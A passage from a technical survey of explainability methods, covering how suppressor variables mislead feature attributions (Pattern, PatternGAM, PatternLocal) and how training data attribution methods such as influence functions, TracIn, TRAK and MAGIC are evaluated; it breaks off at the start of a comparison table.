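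LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients all evaluate a model on inputs unlike its training data. Freiesleben and König object to this practice because equally good models often disagree on such inputs. They compare relying on the model's outputs for them to asking a five-year-old who has never been to school about algebraic topology, since the child may give an answer but it won't help.

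Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ then have the same output on all the training data, but their interventional scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). Each pair of scores is correct for its own function. However, nothing in the data favors one function over another, so the scores partly reflect accidents of training such as the starting values of the weights. The observational scores are (1/2, 1/2) for all three functions.

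Freiesleben and König concede that unrealistic inputs reveal more about a model, which can help with debugging and robustness checks. For most other purposes, they think people want to know how the model behaves where it is at least supposed to work well. The three functions support both parts of this view. As long as the features stay equal, the differences between the functions don't matter. But if a sensor fails and $x_2$ drops to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 1, the outputs become 1, 0 and 3, and only the interventional scores would have shown any sign of this beforehand.

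### Suppressor variables

So far the puzzle has been credit for a feature that the model ignores. It is also possible for the best available model to put a large weight on a feature that is unrelated to the target. Haufe and colleagues show how this happens in a small classification problem, their Example A. The target $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and the features are

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

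where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Someone who guessed $Y$ from $X_2$ alone would be right half the time, the same as with a coin. But $X_2$ does contain information about the noise in $X_1$. The best estimate of $H_1$ from $X_2$ is $(c s_1/s_2)X_2$, and the best classifier subtracts it:

$$f(x) = x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2, \qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

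With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio of the weights is about −1.01, so the feature that is unrelated to the target gets a weight slightly larger in magnitude than the informative one. The subtraction reduces the classifier's error rate from 13.2% with $X_1$ alone to 3.1% with both features.

A suppressor variable, such as $X_2$, is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can make better use of a reading if the patient's age is also an input. In photographs, the lighting or the weather can be a suppressor variable.

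The sign of a suppressor's score is easy to misread. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. Yet if the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% when $C$ is 30, 21% when it is 60 and 0.2% when it is 90, because a large breakfast already accounts for the high reading. The observational Shapley values for carbohydrate are accordingly negative at high intakes, as though a big breakfast protected people from diabetes.

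*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out what the common attribution methods do in Example A. The gradient is the pair of weights, and LIME's scores are roughly proportional to them. The smallest change to the input that flips the model's decision also changes $X_2$. With the numbers above and the weight on $X_1$ scaled to 1, the interventional Shapley values at the input (1, 1) are (1, −1.01).

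Observational Shapley values don't solve the problem. At the same input, they are about (0.45, −0.46). When $X_2$ comes first, it contributes nothing, because $X_2$ alone doesn't help predict the output. When it comes after $X_1$, it helps separate the signal from the noise, so its average contribution over the two orders is still far from zero. Scores that are "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense can therefore be large for a feature that has no association with the target.

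### Whether the model uses the feature

Haufe and colleagues' Example B removes the noise altogether. The target $Y$ and the feature $X_2$ are independent, and the other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model is

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2$$

which recovers $Y$ exactly. Both features have a weight of 1. But the output equals $Y$, and $Y$ is independent of $X_2$, so the output doesn't vary with $X_2$ at all across the data. Haufe and colleagues think that such cases cast doubt on the whole notion of a model "using" a feature.

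Whether the output changes with $X_2$ depends on how $X_2$ changes. If someone edits the data file to raise $x_2$ by 1 and leaves $x_1$ as it was, the output rises by 1. If $X_2$ rises by 1 in the world, $X_1$ simultaneously falls by 1 and the output stays the same. When Haufe and colleagues describe the model as invariant to $X_2$, they mean a change in the world, since the function itself depends on both inputs.

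It seems reasonable to say that the model does use $X_2$, to remove the influence of $X_2$ from the result. Similarly, a cook who weighs flour in a bowl needs the weight of the empty bowl to subtract it from the total, even though the amount of flour doesn't depend on the bowl's weight.

This matters a great deal if $X_2$ is a protected attribute such as sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A model given a patient's sex can correct for this difference, but a clinician who sees a high score for sex may conclude that sex is related to the disease.

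Suppose that $X_2$ in Example B represents sex. The model's output is independent of sex, even though sex has a large attribution score. An auditor might take the score as evidence of discrimination and have the column deleted. That would leave only $X_1 = Y - X_2$, which has a correlation of −0.71 with $X_2$ when $Y$ and $X_2$ have equal variance. Deleting the column would therefore create the dependence on sex that the auditor wanted to prevent.

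### The case for requiring association with the target

Haufe and colleagues propose that attribution methods should have the statistical association property (SAP). A method has it if a nonzero score, beyond what chance would produce, always indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Haufe and colleagues argue that three uses of attributions all require the SAP. The first is diagnosis, in which an expert checks whether the highlighted features make sense. A doctor who knows that a disease has nothing to do with age might reject an excellent model because age scored highly. The second is scientific discovery, where researchers would waste experiments on a suppressor. The third is finding something to change, such as a medication in intensive care. Changing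 a suppressor can alter the model's prediction but not what happens to the patient.

They don't regard a statistical association with the target as sufficient. In Example A, $X_1$ is associated with the target $Y$, but changing $X_1$ would not change $Y$, because $X_1$ is a consequence of $Y$ and not a cause. The misleading asthma score in the pneumonia model would also meet this criterion, because the association was real in the data.

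A defender of ordinary attribution can reply that a nonzero score for a suppressor correctly describes the model. A developer who wants to prune unnecessary inputs needs this information, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. In Example A, a method with the SAP gives $X_2$ a score of zero, but dropping $X_2$ for that reason would raise the error rate from 3.1% to 13.2%.

The reply also applies to some kinds of diagnosis. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ come from two sensors that pick up the same background noise, and that a technician moves one so that they no longer share it. The trained model keeps subtracting $X_2$, which now adds noise instead of cancelling it, and the error rate rises to 19.1%, worse than using $X_1$ alone. Anyone responsible for the system would want to know beforehand how heavily it depends on the second sensor, and a score of zero would hide this. So the SAP is necessary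 for using an attribution to learn about the target, but not for every check on whether the software will keep working.

One of the axioms behind integrated gradients contradicts the SAP. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, the axiom requires a nonzero score for that feature. In Example B, moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (0, 1) changes only $x_2$, and the output goes from 0 to 1. The axiom therefore requires a nonzero score for $X_2$, while the SAP requires a score of zero, so no method can satisfy both.

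The SAP also has trouble with interactions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be −1 or 1 with equal chance, independently of each other, and let $Y = X_1X_2$. Neither feature by itself is associated with $Y$, but together they determine it completely. A method with the SAP must give both of them zero. Martin and Haufe use a product of two features to argue that looking at features one at a time is not enough. (They code the features as 0 and 1, but the example needs −1 and 1, since otherwise each feature is associated with the product.)

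This poses a difficulty for the argument from discovery. Haufe and colleagues' own example of a discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of several genes, and each of those genes might show no association with the disease by itself. A simple statistical test can't separate such genes from suppressors, because both are independent of the target on their own and become informative only when another feature is present. Martin and Haufe tell them apart by adding knowledge of which variables affect which, and their method gives carbohydrate a score of zero in the breakfast example.

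As a practical compromise, Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest finding the features associated with the target and those the model depends on, then taking the overlap. Keeping both lists may be more useful. A feature that the model depends on but that is not associated with the target on its own could be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and it deserves a closer look.

### Readable models and removal tests

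Using a simpler model doesn't avoid suppressors. The classifier in Example A is about as simple as a model can be, and its weights are optimal for the data. Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual way of reading such weights tacitly assumes that the features are independent. Simplicity still helps somewhat, because a model with few features has fewer to investigate.

Generalized additive models, which include the later pneumonia model, have the same weakness. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, point out that a curve in such a model can slope up or down for a feature unrelated to the target. A doctor can see from the curve exactly how the model uses the feature, but not whether patients with higher values fare any differently. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, add that these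 models are often not identifiable, meaning that the data don't determine which of several versions is right. They urge restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

Researchers often check attributions with a removal test, in which they remove the highest-scoring features and measure how much worse the model gets. If the errors increase a lot, they call the attribution faithful. A suppressor passes this test easily. Setting the weight of $X_2$ to zero in Example A raises the error rate to 13.2%, and so does retraining the classifier without it. Shuffling $X_2$ among the cases has the same effect as moving the sensor and raises the error rate to 19.1%. The test correctly confirms that the model needs the feature, but people often take the result as confirmation that the feature carries information about the target.

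Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark of 8 by 8 pixel images to measure how often attributions pick out suppressors. A pattern in the upper left and lower left corners depends on the class of the image. A second pattern, independent of the class, covers the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right pixels therefore contain no information about the class, but a model can use them to remove the second pattern from the upper left. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them.

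Each method's score is its AUC, here the chance that a pixel with a real association to the class outranks one without. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, not much better than guessing, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP, with a setting that takes correlations into account, did moderately well. The best methods, including one called Pattern, came close to 1. In an example dataset, permutation importance gave the uninformative upper right corner much higher scores than the informative lower left.

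The benchmark measures only whether a method finds pixels associated with the class. Pattern estimates that association directly, so its success is not surprising. The ranking might well be reversed if the test were to predict which pixels the classifier can do without. Wilming and colleagues also caution that suppressors may matter more in some fields than in others. Still, the results show that a user who takes LIME's top pixels as informative about the class will often be wrong, even with a simple and accurate model.

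In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether attribution methods for image models highlight features because they are informative or merely because they stand out. The experiment, summarised in slides by Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026), used pictures of dogs and cats. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In another, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. Whichever set a model had trained on, the attributions gave the watermark significant importance whenever it appeared in a test picture.

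For two of these three training sets, it would be wrong to conclude from a highlighted watermark that the model had learned a shortcut, although researchers have often interpreted highlighted watermarks this way. The scores might still describe the model accurately, since a watermark could easily disturb the output of a network trained without watermarks. Comparing the scores with the training data would show whether the watermark had ever helped predict the label.

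### Pattern, PatternGAM and PatternLocal

The Pattern method keeps the model but asks a different question about it. Instead of reporting a feature's weight, it reports how the feature varies together with the output across the data:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(X_j, f(X))}{\text{Var}(f(X))}$$

In Example A, the covariance between $X_2$ and the output is

$$\text{Cov}\Big(X_2,\; X_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}X_2\Big) = c\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

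so the suppressor gets a score of zero. For $X_1$ the covariance is 1.29. In Example B, the output equals $Y$, and the covariance with $X_2$ is again zero.

When ordinary least squares fits a linear model without restrictions, each feature has the same covariance with the model's output as with the target. Attribution scores based on this covariance must therefore be zero for any feature that is uncorrelated with the target. But the scores also reflect the data more than the model, since they could be computed from the features and the target without a model.

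The guarantee holds only if the model cancels the noise completely. Suppose a developer uses $X_1$ alone as the model in Example A. The output still contains the noise in $X_1$, so it has a covariance of 0.51 with $X_2$. Pattern would then credit $X_2$, which is unrelated to the target and ignored by the model, so it would answer both questions wrongly. Models whose training keeps the weights small could have a milder form of the same problem.

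PatternGAM, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to additive models. It replaces the raw feature with the model's curve for that feature:

$$a_i = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(f_i(X_i),\, g(\hat{Y})\big)}{\text{Var}\big(g(\hat{Y})\big)}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction, and $g$ converts it to the scale on which the curves add up, such as log-odds. Because the raw curves can have any scale, the method refits each one separately to the target. This flattens the curve of a feature that does not predict the target on its own.

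Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to a model that predicts deaths from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. They found classical suppressors, which were uninformative about death but still had sloping curves, and what they call negative suppressors, which were somewhat informative but used by the model in the opposite direction. Other features predicted death well alone but played no part in the full model. The original curves described the model accurately, but a doctor reading only those curves would have misjudged all of these features.

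PatternLocal extends the approach to models that are neither linear nor additive. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start with a local linear explanation from LIME, Kernel SHAP or the gradient, with weights $w$. They apply these weights to real training examples, giving more importance to examples close to the input, and measure how each feature varies together with the result:

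$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\Pi}(X, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}_{\Pi}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w^{\top}X$$

The subscript $\Pi$ marks the weighting by closeness, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby.

They illustrate the method with an interaction. Two hidden signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, determine the class, which depends on whether their signs match. The model receives $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise, and the best function to use is

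$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

At a point where $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$, the slopes of this function are (2, 1, −1), so the gradient gives the suppressor $x_3$ a score of the same size as that of $x_2$ but with the opposite sign. PatternLocal's score for $x_3$ is proportional to $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, while the scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ stay the same. In a simulation with 2,500 cases, the score for $x_3$ was almost zero.

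Read strictly, the SAP is violated by this result, because neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone is associated with the class. Most people would still want this result. PatternLocal can assign importance to features that matter only in combination because it works within a neighbourhood, where raising $x_1$ moves the output in a definite direction.

Gjølbye and colleagues then tested the method on larger images of Tetris-like shapes in front of noise, using classifiers that were at least 90% accurate. PatternLocal located the shapes much better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on an interaction or when the shapes moved and rotated. But when the shapes moved in front of smoothed noise, which creates suppressor pixels, two simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model did as well or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no clear edges, the filters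 failed, and PatternLocal matched the lesions more closely than LIME did.

Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method on images for which they knew the right answer. That makes the comparison fair, but a hospital would not have such answers for its own scans, so the method could do less well there. They also report physiologically plausible explanations for recordings of brain activity, but this evidence is weaker because nobody knows the correct scores for those recordings.

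PatternLocal needs access to representative training data near each input, which privacy rules may prevent. It also assumes that a given position in the input means roughly the same thing from one example to the next. This holds for brain scans taken from a standard angle, but often not for ordinary photographs, where a dog can appear anywhere in the frame.

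## Tracing an output to training examples

PatternLocal needs training data to calculate its scores, but it scores features. Training data attribution methods instead score each training example by how much it changed a model's output. For a prediction from the pneumonia model, such a method would give a score to every patient in the training records. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts this approach with heatmaps, which score the words of the input.

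### A model that ignores its input

Suppose a model predicts the average of its training values, whatever the input. If those values are 2, 4 and 9, it always predicts 5. Every feature attribution for this model is correctly zero, because changing the input never changes the output. The training data still affect the prediction, since a model trained without the 9 would predict 3.

The leave-one-out effect of a training example $z_i$ is the difference between the output of a model trained on all the data $D$ and the output of a model trained without that example:

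$$\Delta_i = f(x; D) - f(x; D \setminus \{z_i\})$$

| Training value | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | −1.5 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | +2 | +1.33 |

The last column contains approximations that don't require retraining.

A model trained on the values 5, 5 and 5 would be the same function, but leaving out any one of its examples would not change it. The function and a baseline are enough to calculate many feature attributions, but not leave-one-out effects.

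### The influence function

Finding every leave-one-out effect exactly means retraining the model once for each example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided this by adapting a tool from statistics. The influence function measures how fast the output changes when an example's weight in training changes by a tiny amount. It then assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate until the example is gone:

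$$\Delta_i \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Each part of the formula has a separate job:

- $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i)$ is the slope of the loss on the training example. It is close to zero if the model already fits that example well.
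- $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, known as the Hessian. Its inverse allows a large movement of the parameters in directions that hardly affect the fit to the data, and a small one in directions that would spoil it.
- $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output for $x$.

Koh and Liang tested the formula without some of these parts, using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the term for training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many images. Without the Hessian, every 7 in the training set appeared to help the model recognise a 7 in the test set, although many made it harder.

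For the averaging model, let the loss be half the squared error. The slope of the loss for 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian and the slope of the output are both 1. The formula gives 4/3, or about 1.33, although the true effect is 2. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the average changes at a constant rate as the weight of 9 falls. Each further reduction actually has a larger effect than the one before, because the other two values make up more of the average. For an average of $n$ values, the true effect is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, which is 1.5 times for three values and about 1.001 times for a thousand.

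This method is harder to apply to neural networks. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Koh and Liang did so for a small network trained on handwritten digits. For the 100 most influential training images, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured by retraining. But they started each retraining from the already trained network instead of from random parameters.

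That choice turned out to matter. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three of them accounted for most of it:

- The influence function describes a model that continues from its current parameters, not one that starts afresh.
- Researchers usually add a constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this keeps the parameters close to their current values.
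- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of what retraining changes is due to the extra training.

The errors from the straight-line assumption and from solving the equations were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something different, which is roughly how the finished model would change if it stopped fitting one example but kept its other predictions much the same. That estimate may be enough for a developer looking for mislabelled examples, but it is less useful for finding out what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the example.

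### Four children in a hospital dataset

In one experiment, Koh and Liang found a problem with the data that was hard to see in the model's weights. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would soon be readmitted to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had been readmitted. The researchers deliberately removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

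The weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But Koh and Liang calculated influence scores for one misclassified child and found that the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. They also measured the effect of changing a training example's features, and found that the feature marking these four patients as children contributed a lot to their influence.

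The influence scores identified the right records, but to understand what was wrong with those records, someone would still have to find out that 20 other children were missing. The asthma rule would be harder to explain this way. Influence scores would probably lead a doctor to asthmatic patients who survived, but those patients' records don't mention intensive care.

### Following the training run

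The influence function uses only the finished parameters. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, follows the training run instead. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the loss on some of the examples. TracIn estimates how much the steps that used $z_i$ also reduced the loss on a test case $z$, and adds up these reductions:

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

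Here $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, and $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at that point.

Such a sum can differ a lot from a leave-one-out effect. Suppose a model's prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value in turn. With the order 9, 4, 2, the prediction moves to 4.5, then 4.25, then 3.125. Adding up movements credits 9 with the full 4.5, but the later steps undid most of that movement. Without 9, the model would have ended at 2, so the leave-one-out effect is only 1.125. With the order 2, 4, 9, the last step raises the prediction from 2.5 to 5.75. No later step undoes this, so both measures give 3.25.

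*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) accounts for the later steps by working backwards through the whole training run and calculating how a small change in an example's weight would carry through them to the output. For 9, this gives the correct 1.125 in one order and 3.25 in the other.

### Datamodels and TRAK

It is also possible to learn the scores from many actual retrainings. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random subsets of the data and then fitted a linear function that predicts the output for one test image from the list of training examples in the subset $S$:

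$$g(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of example $i$. The procedure is the same as LIME's, except that it uses training examples in place of words and requires a full training run for every sample. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. They report training 40,000 networks a day on a machine with eight processors, so this would take about a week on one such machine.

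The predictions correlated with the average actual outputs on new subsets at above 0.99. Using the scores, Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, less than 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make the networks misclassify that image.

The scores depend on the size of the subsets. For the averaging model, the three pairs of training values give predictions of 3, 5.5 and 6.5. Scores of 1, 2 and 4.5 (with $\beta_0 = 0$) reproduce all three exactly. But the scores for the full set add up to 7.5, while the model predicts 5.

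Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, looked for similar accuracy at a much lower cost. Their method has five steps:

1. Replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. This turns it into a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients.
2. Shrink those gradients, which can have millions of entries, by multiplying them by a random matrix that roughly preserves the relations between them.
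3. Apply a known formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data.
5. Move all the scores towards zero and set the small ones to exactly zero, since most training examples should have no effect on a given prediction.

The formula in the third step is

$$\tau(x) = \phi(x)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

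where $\phi(x)$ is the shrunken gradient for the test case, $\Phi$ contains those of the training examples, and $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$ does the work of the inverse Hessian. $Q$ multiplies each example's score by one minus the probability that the network gives to its correct label, so examples that the network is already sure about count for little.

Park and colleagues dropped a correction from the original formula because it hardly affected their results. For the averaging model, the equivalent correction divides 1.33 by 1 − 1/3, which gives exactly 2. The correction matters in this model because each value is a third of the data. TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and used, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

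### Checking scores against retraining

Park and colleagues also proposed the usual test of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score. They chose 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. To predict the output for a given half, they added up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the average outputs of the retrained networks:

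$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(x; S_j)\big\}_j,\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_j\Big)$$

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, not their size. For the three pairs of values in the averaging example, the influence estimates add up to −1.33, 0.33 and 1. The actual predictions are 3, 5.5 and 6.5, which are in the same order, so the influence function gets a perfect score even though it underestimates every effect by a third. The predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC (a way of approximating the influence function for large networks) had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them.

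MAGIC did much better on both counts. When the researchers dropped a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, its predictions of the losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also tested it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on example instructions and answers. MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

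The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which predicts the average behaviour of many training runs. In these tests, the researchers kept the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, and asked what would have happened to one particular model. MAGIC also needs three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it must repeat this work for every output traced. That is manageable for one output but prohibitive for thousands. TRAK and EK-FAC need more computation to set up but very little more for each extra output.

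### Groups of examples and the luck of the training run

The sum of individual scores can misstate a group's effect even when each score is exact. Removing both 2 and 9 would lower the averaging model's prediction by 1, to 4, but their separate leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.5, and their influence estimates to 0.33. In a large dataset, this error is small for a few examples but can be serious for a large group. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) reduced the error for linear models by adding a second-order term. MAGIC is less accurate when 20% of the data are left out than when 1% are.

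Removing a group of training examples can have an effect that removing any one of them does not. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough for a model to learn it, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that directly predicting the result for a whole subset preserves such joint effects better than adding up individual scores.

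Training also involves chance, because networks usually start from random parameters and go through the data in random order. The halving model ended at 3.125 with one order of the same three values and at 5.75 with another. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK vary considerably when researchers reshuffle the data. In one case, an example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

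In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise as a ratio $\lambda$, the variance between networks retrained on the same subset divided by the variance due to changing the subset. For a typical CIFAR-10 test image, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so chance affected the output much more than the choice of training images did. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

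This noise makes attribution methods look worse than they are. If researchers average $R$ retrainings per subset, the correlation they measure is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

With the usual five retrainings per subset and $\lambda = 3.43$, even a method that predicted the average output perfectly would have a measured correlation of only 0.77. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two retrainings per subset. Their corrections can also reproduce the standard five-retraining score with a half to a fifth as many retrainings in total.

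Measuring the effects of individual examples takes much more computation. To check the leave-one-out effects of 50 examples on a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of the 50 examples.

Averaging over seeds also changes the question from whether a certain book caused a particular model's answer to how the book affects answers across training runs. A company deciding whether to include the book next time should care about the average. But Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that some examples greatly change how outputs vary between runs without changing their mean, so an average can miss their effect.

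### What matters to a language model

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers often test whether attribution methods can find documents known to be the source of a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on invented facts that it could not have learned anywhere else, such as the value that a made-up function always returns.

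When one document stated each fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC found it 70% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's share almost to zero. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that doesn't use the model, did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

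Part of the drop may not be an error. If 50 documents state a fact, leaving out one of them probably changes very little, so a low score could correctly estimate its leave-one-out effect. But a person looking for the source of an answer would want to see those documents.

Yu and colleagues also found a real flaw in standard methods. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens of a document, but these methods average over all of them. They also use gradients that almost vanish for any token the model predicts confidently, including the tokens that state the fact. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. It found all of them after the researchers changed the loss used for the gradients and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The new loss also improved three methods by up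 to 4.9 times on another benchmark that does involve retraining.

The results are less clear for knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern or fact, they compared a model trained on all the text with one trained without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences.

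The best results were for sentences such as "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30%. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant, since "the boy hurt his knee" could also help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself". These rankings compared each training sentence's influence on a correct and an incorrect version of the test sentence. For some patterns, including reflexives, ranking by influence on the correct version alone wasn't enough, which is a problem for anyone who doesn't already know the right answer.

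Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital. With the method that was most consistent overall, 19% mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22%, partly overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to a rescaling step that increases the weight of a single mention in a very short text.

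Sentences that mention only the capital may still have contributed. Deleting the relevant sentences for all the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the models must have got many answers from indirect evidence or from general habits of guessing. Larger models may be similar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time.

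Open-ended writing has no known set of correct source examples to check an attribution against. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that a generated text may combine facts, style and structure that don't correspond to any single training example. In its retraining check, which covered only four texts, removing the examples its method ranked highest made the model worse at predicting a text than removing those chosen by BM25 or two other attribution methods.

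Which training text has the most influence can also depend on the stage of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed 18 versions of the Pythia model through 154 saved checkpoints each. The kinds of text that moved a model most towards its final parameters changed consistently during training.

### What an example taught the model

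A list of influential examples doesn't show what the model learned from them. A sentence about Buenos Aires could have taught a model a fact, a date format or just that the name is common. In Koh and Liang's image experiments, some of the training pictures that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs, and their influence scores don't show what the network learned from them. Scores for individual tokens or features of a training example narrow the possibilities, as they did for the children in the hospital data. To establish what the model learned, someone would have to change that part of the example and retrain the model.

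People outside the company that built a model usually can't use these methods, because all of them require the training examples and most also require the model's parameters. The companies behind the leading commercial models publish neither. Some developers release the parameters but not the pretraining data, which is one reason researchers often study facts they have added themselves by fine-tuning. These experiments show how well the methods work, but the researchers still can't trace what such a model learned before they received it.

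### Features, data and components

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that feature attribution and training data attribution have much in common with a third kind, component attribution, which scores a model's internal parts, such as single units, attention heads or whole layers. Causal tracing, for example, runs a network on a normal input, on a corrupted version, and on the corrupted version again with one component reset to its value from the normal run. The component's score is how much of the original output the reset restores.

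The same techniques appear in all three fields:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
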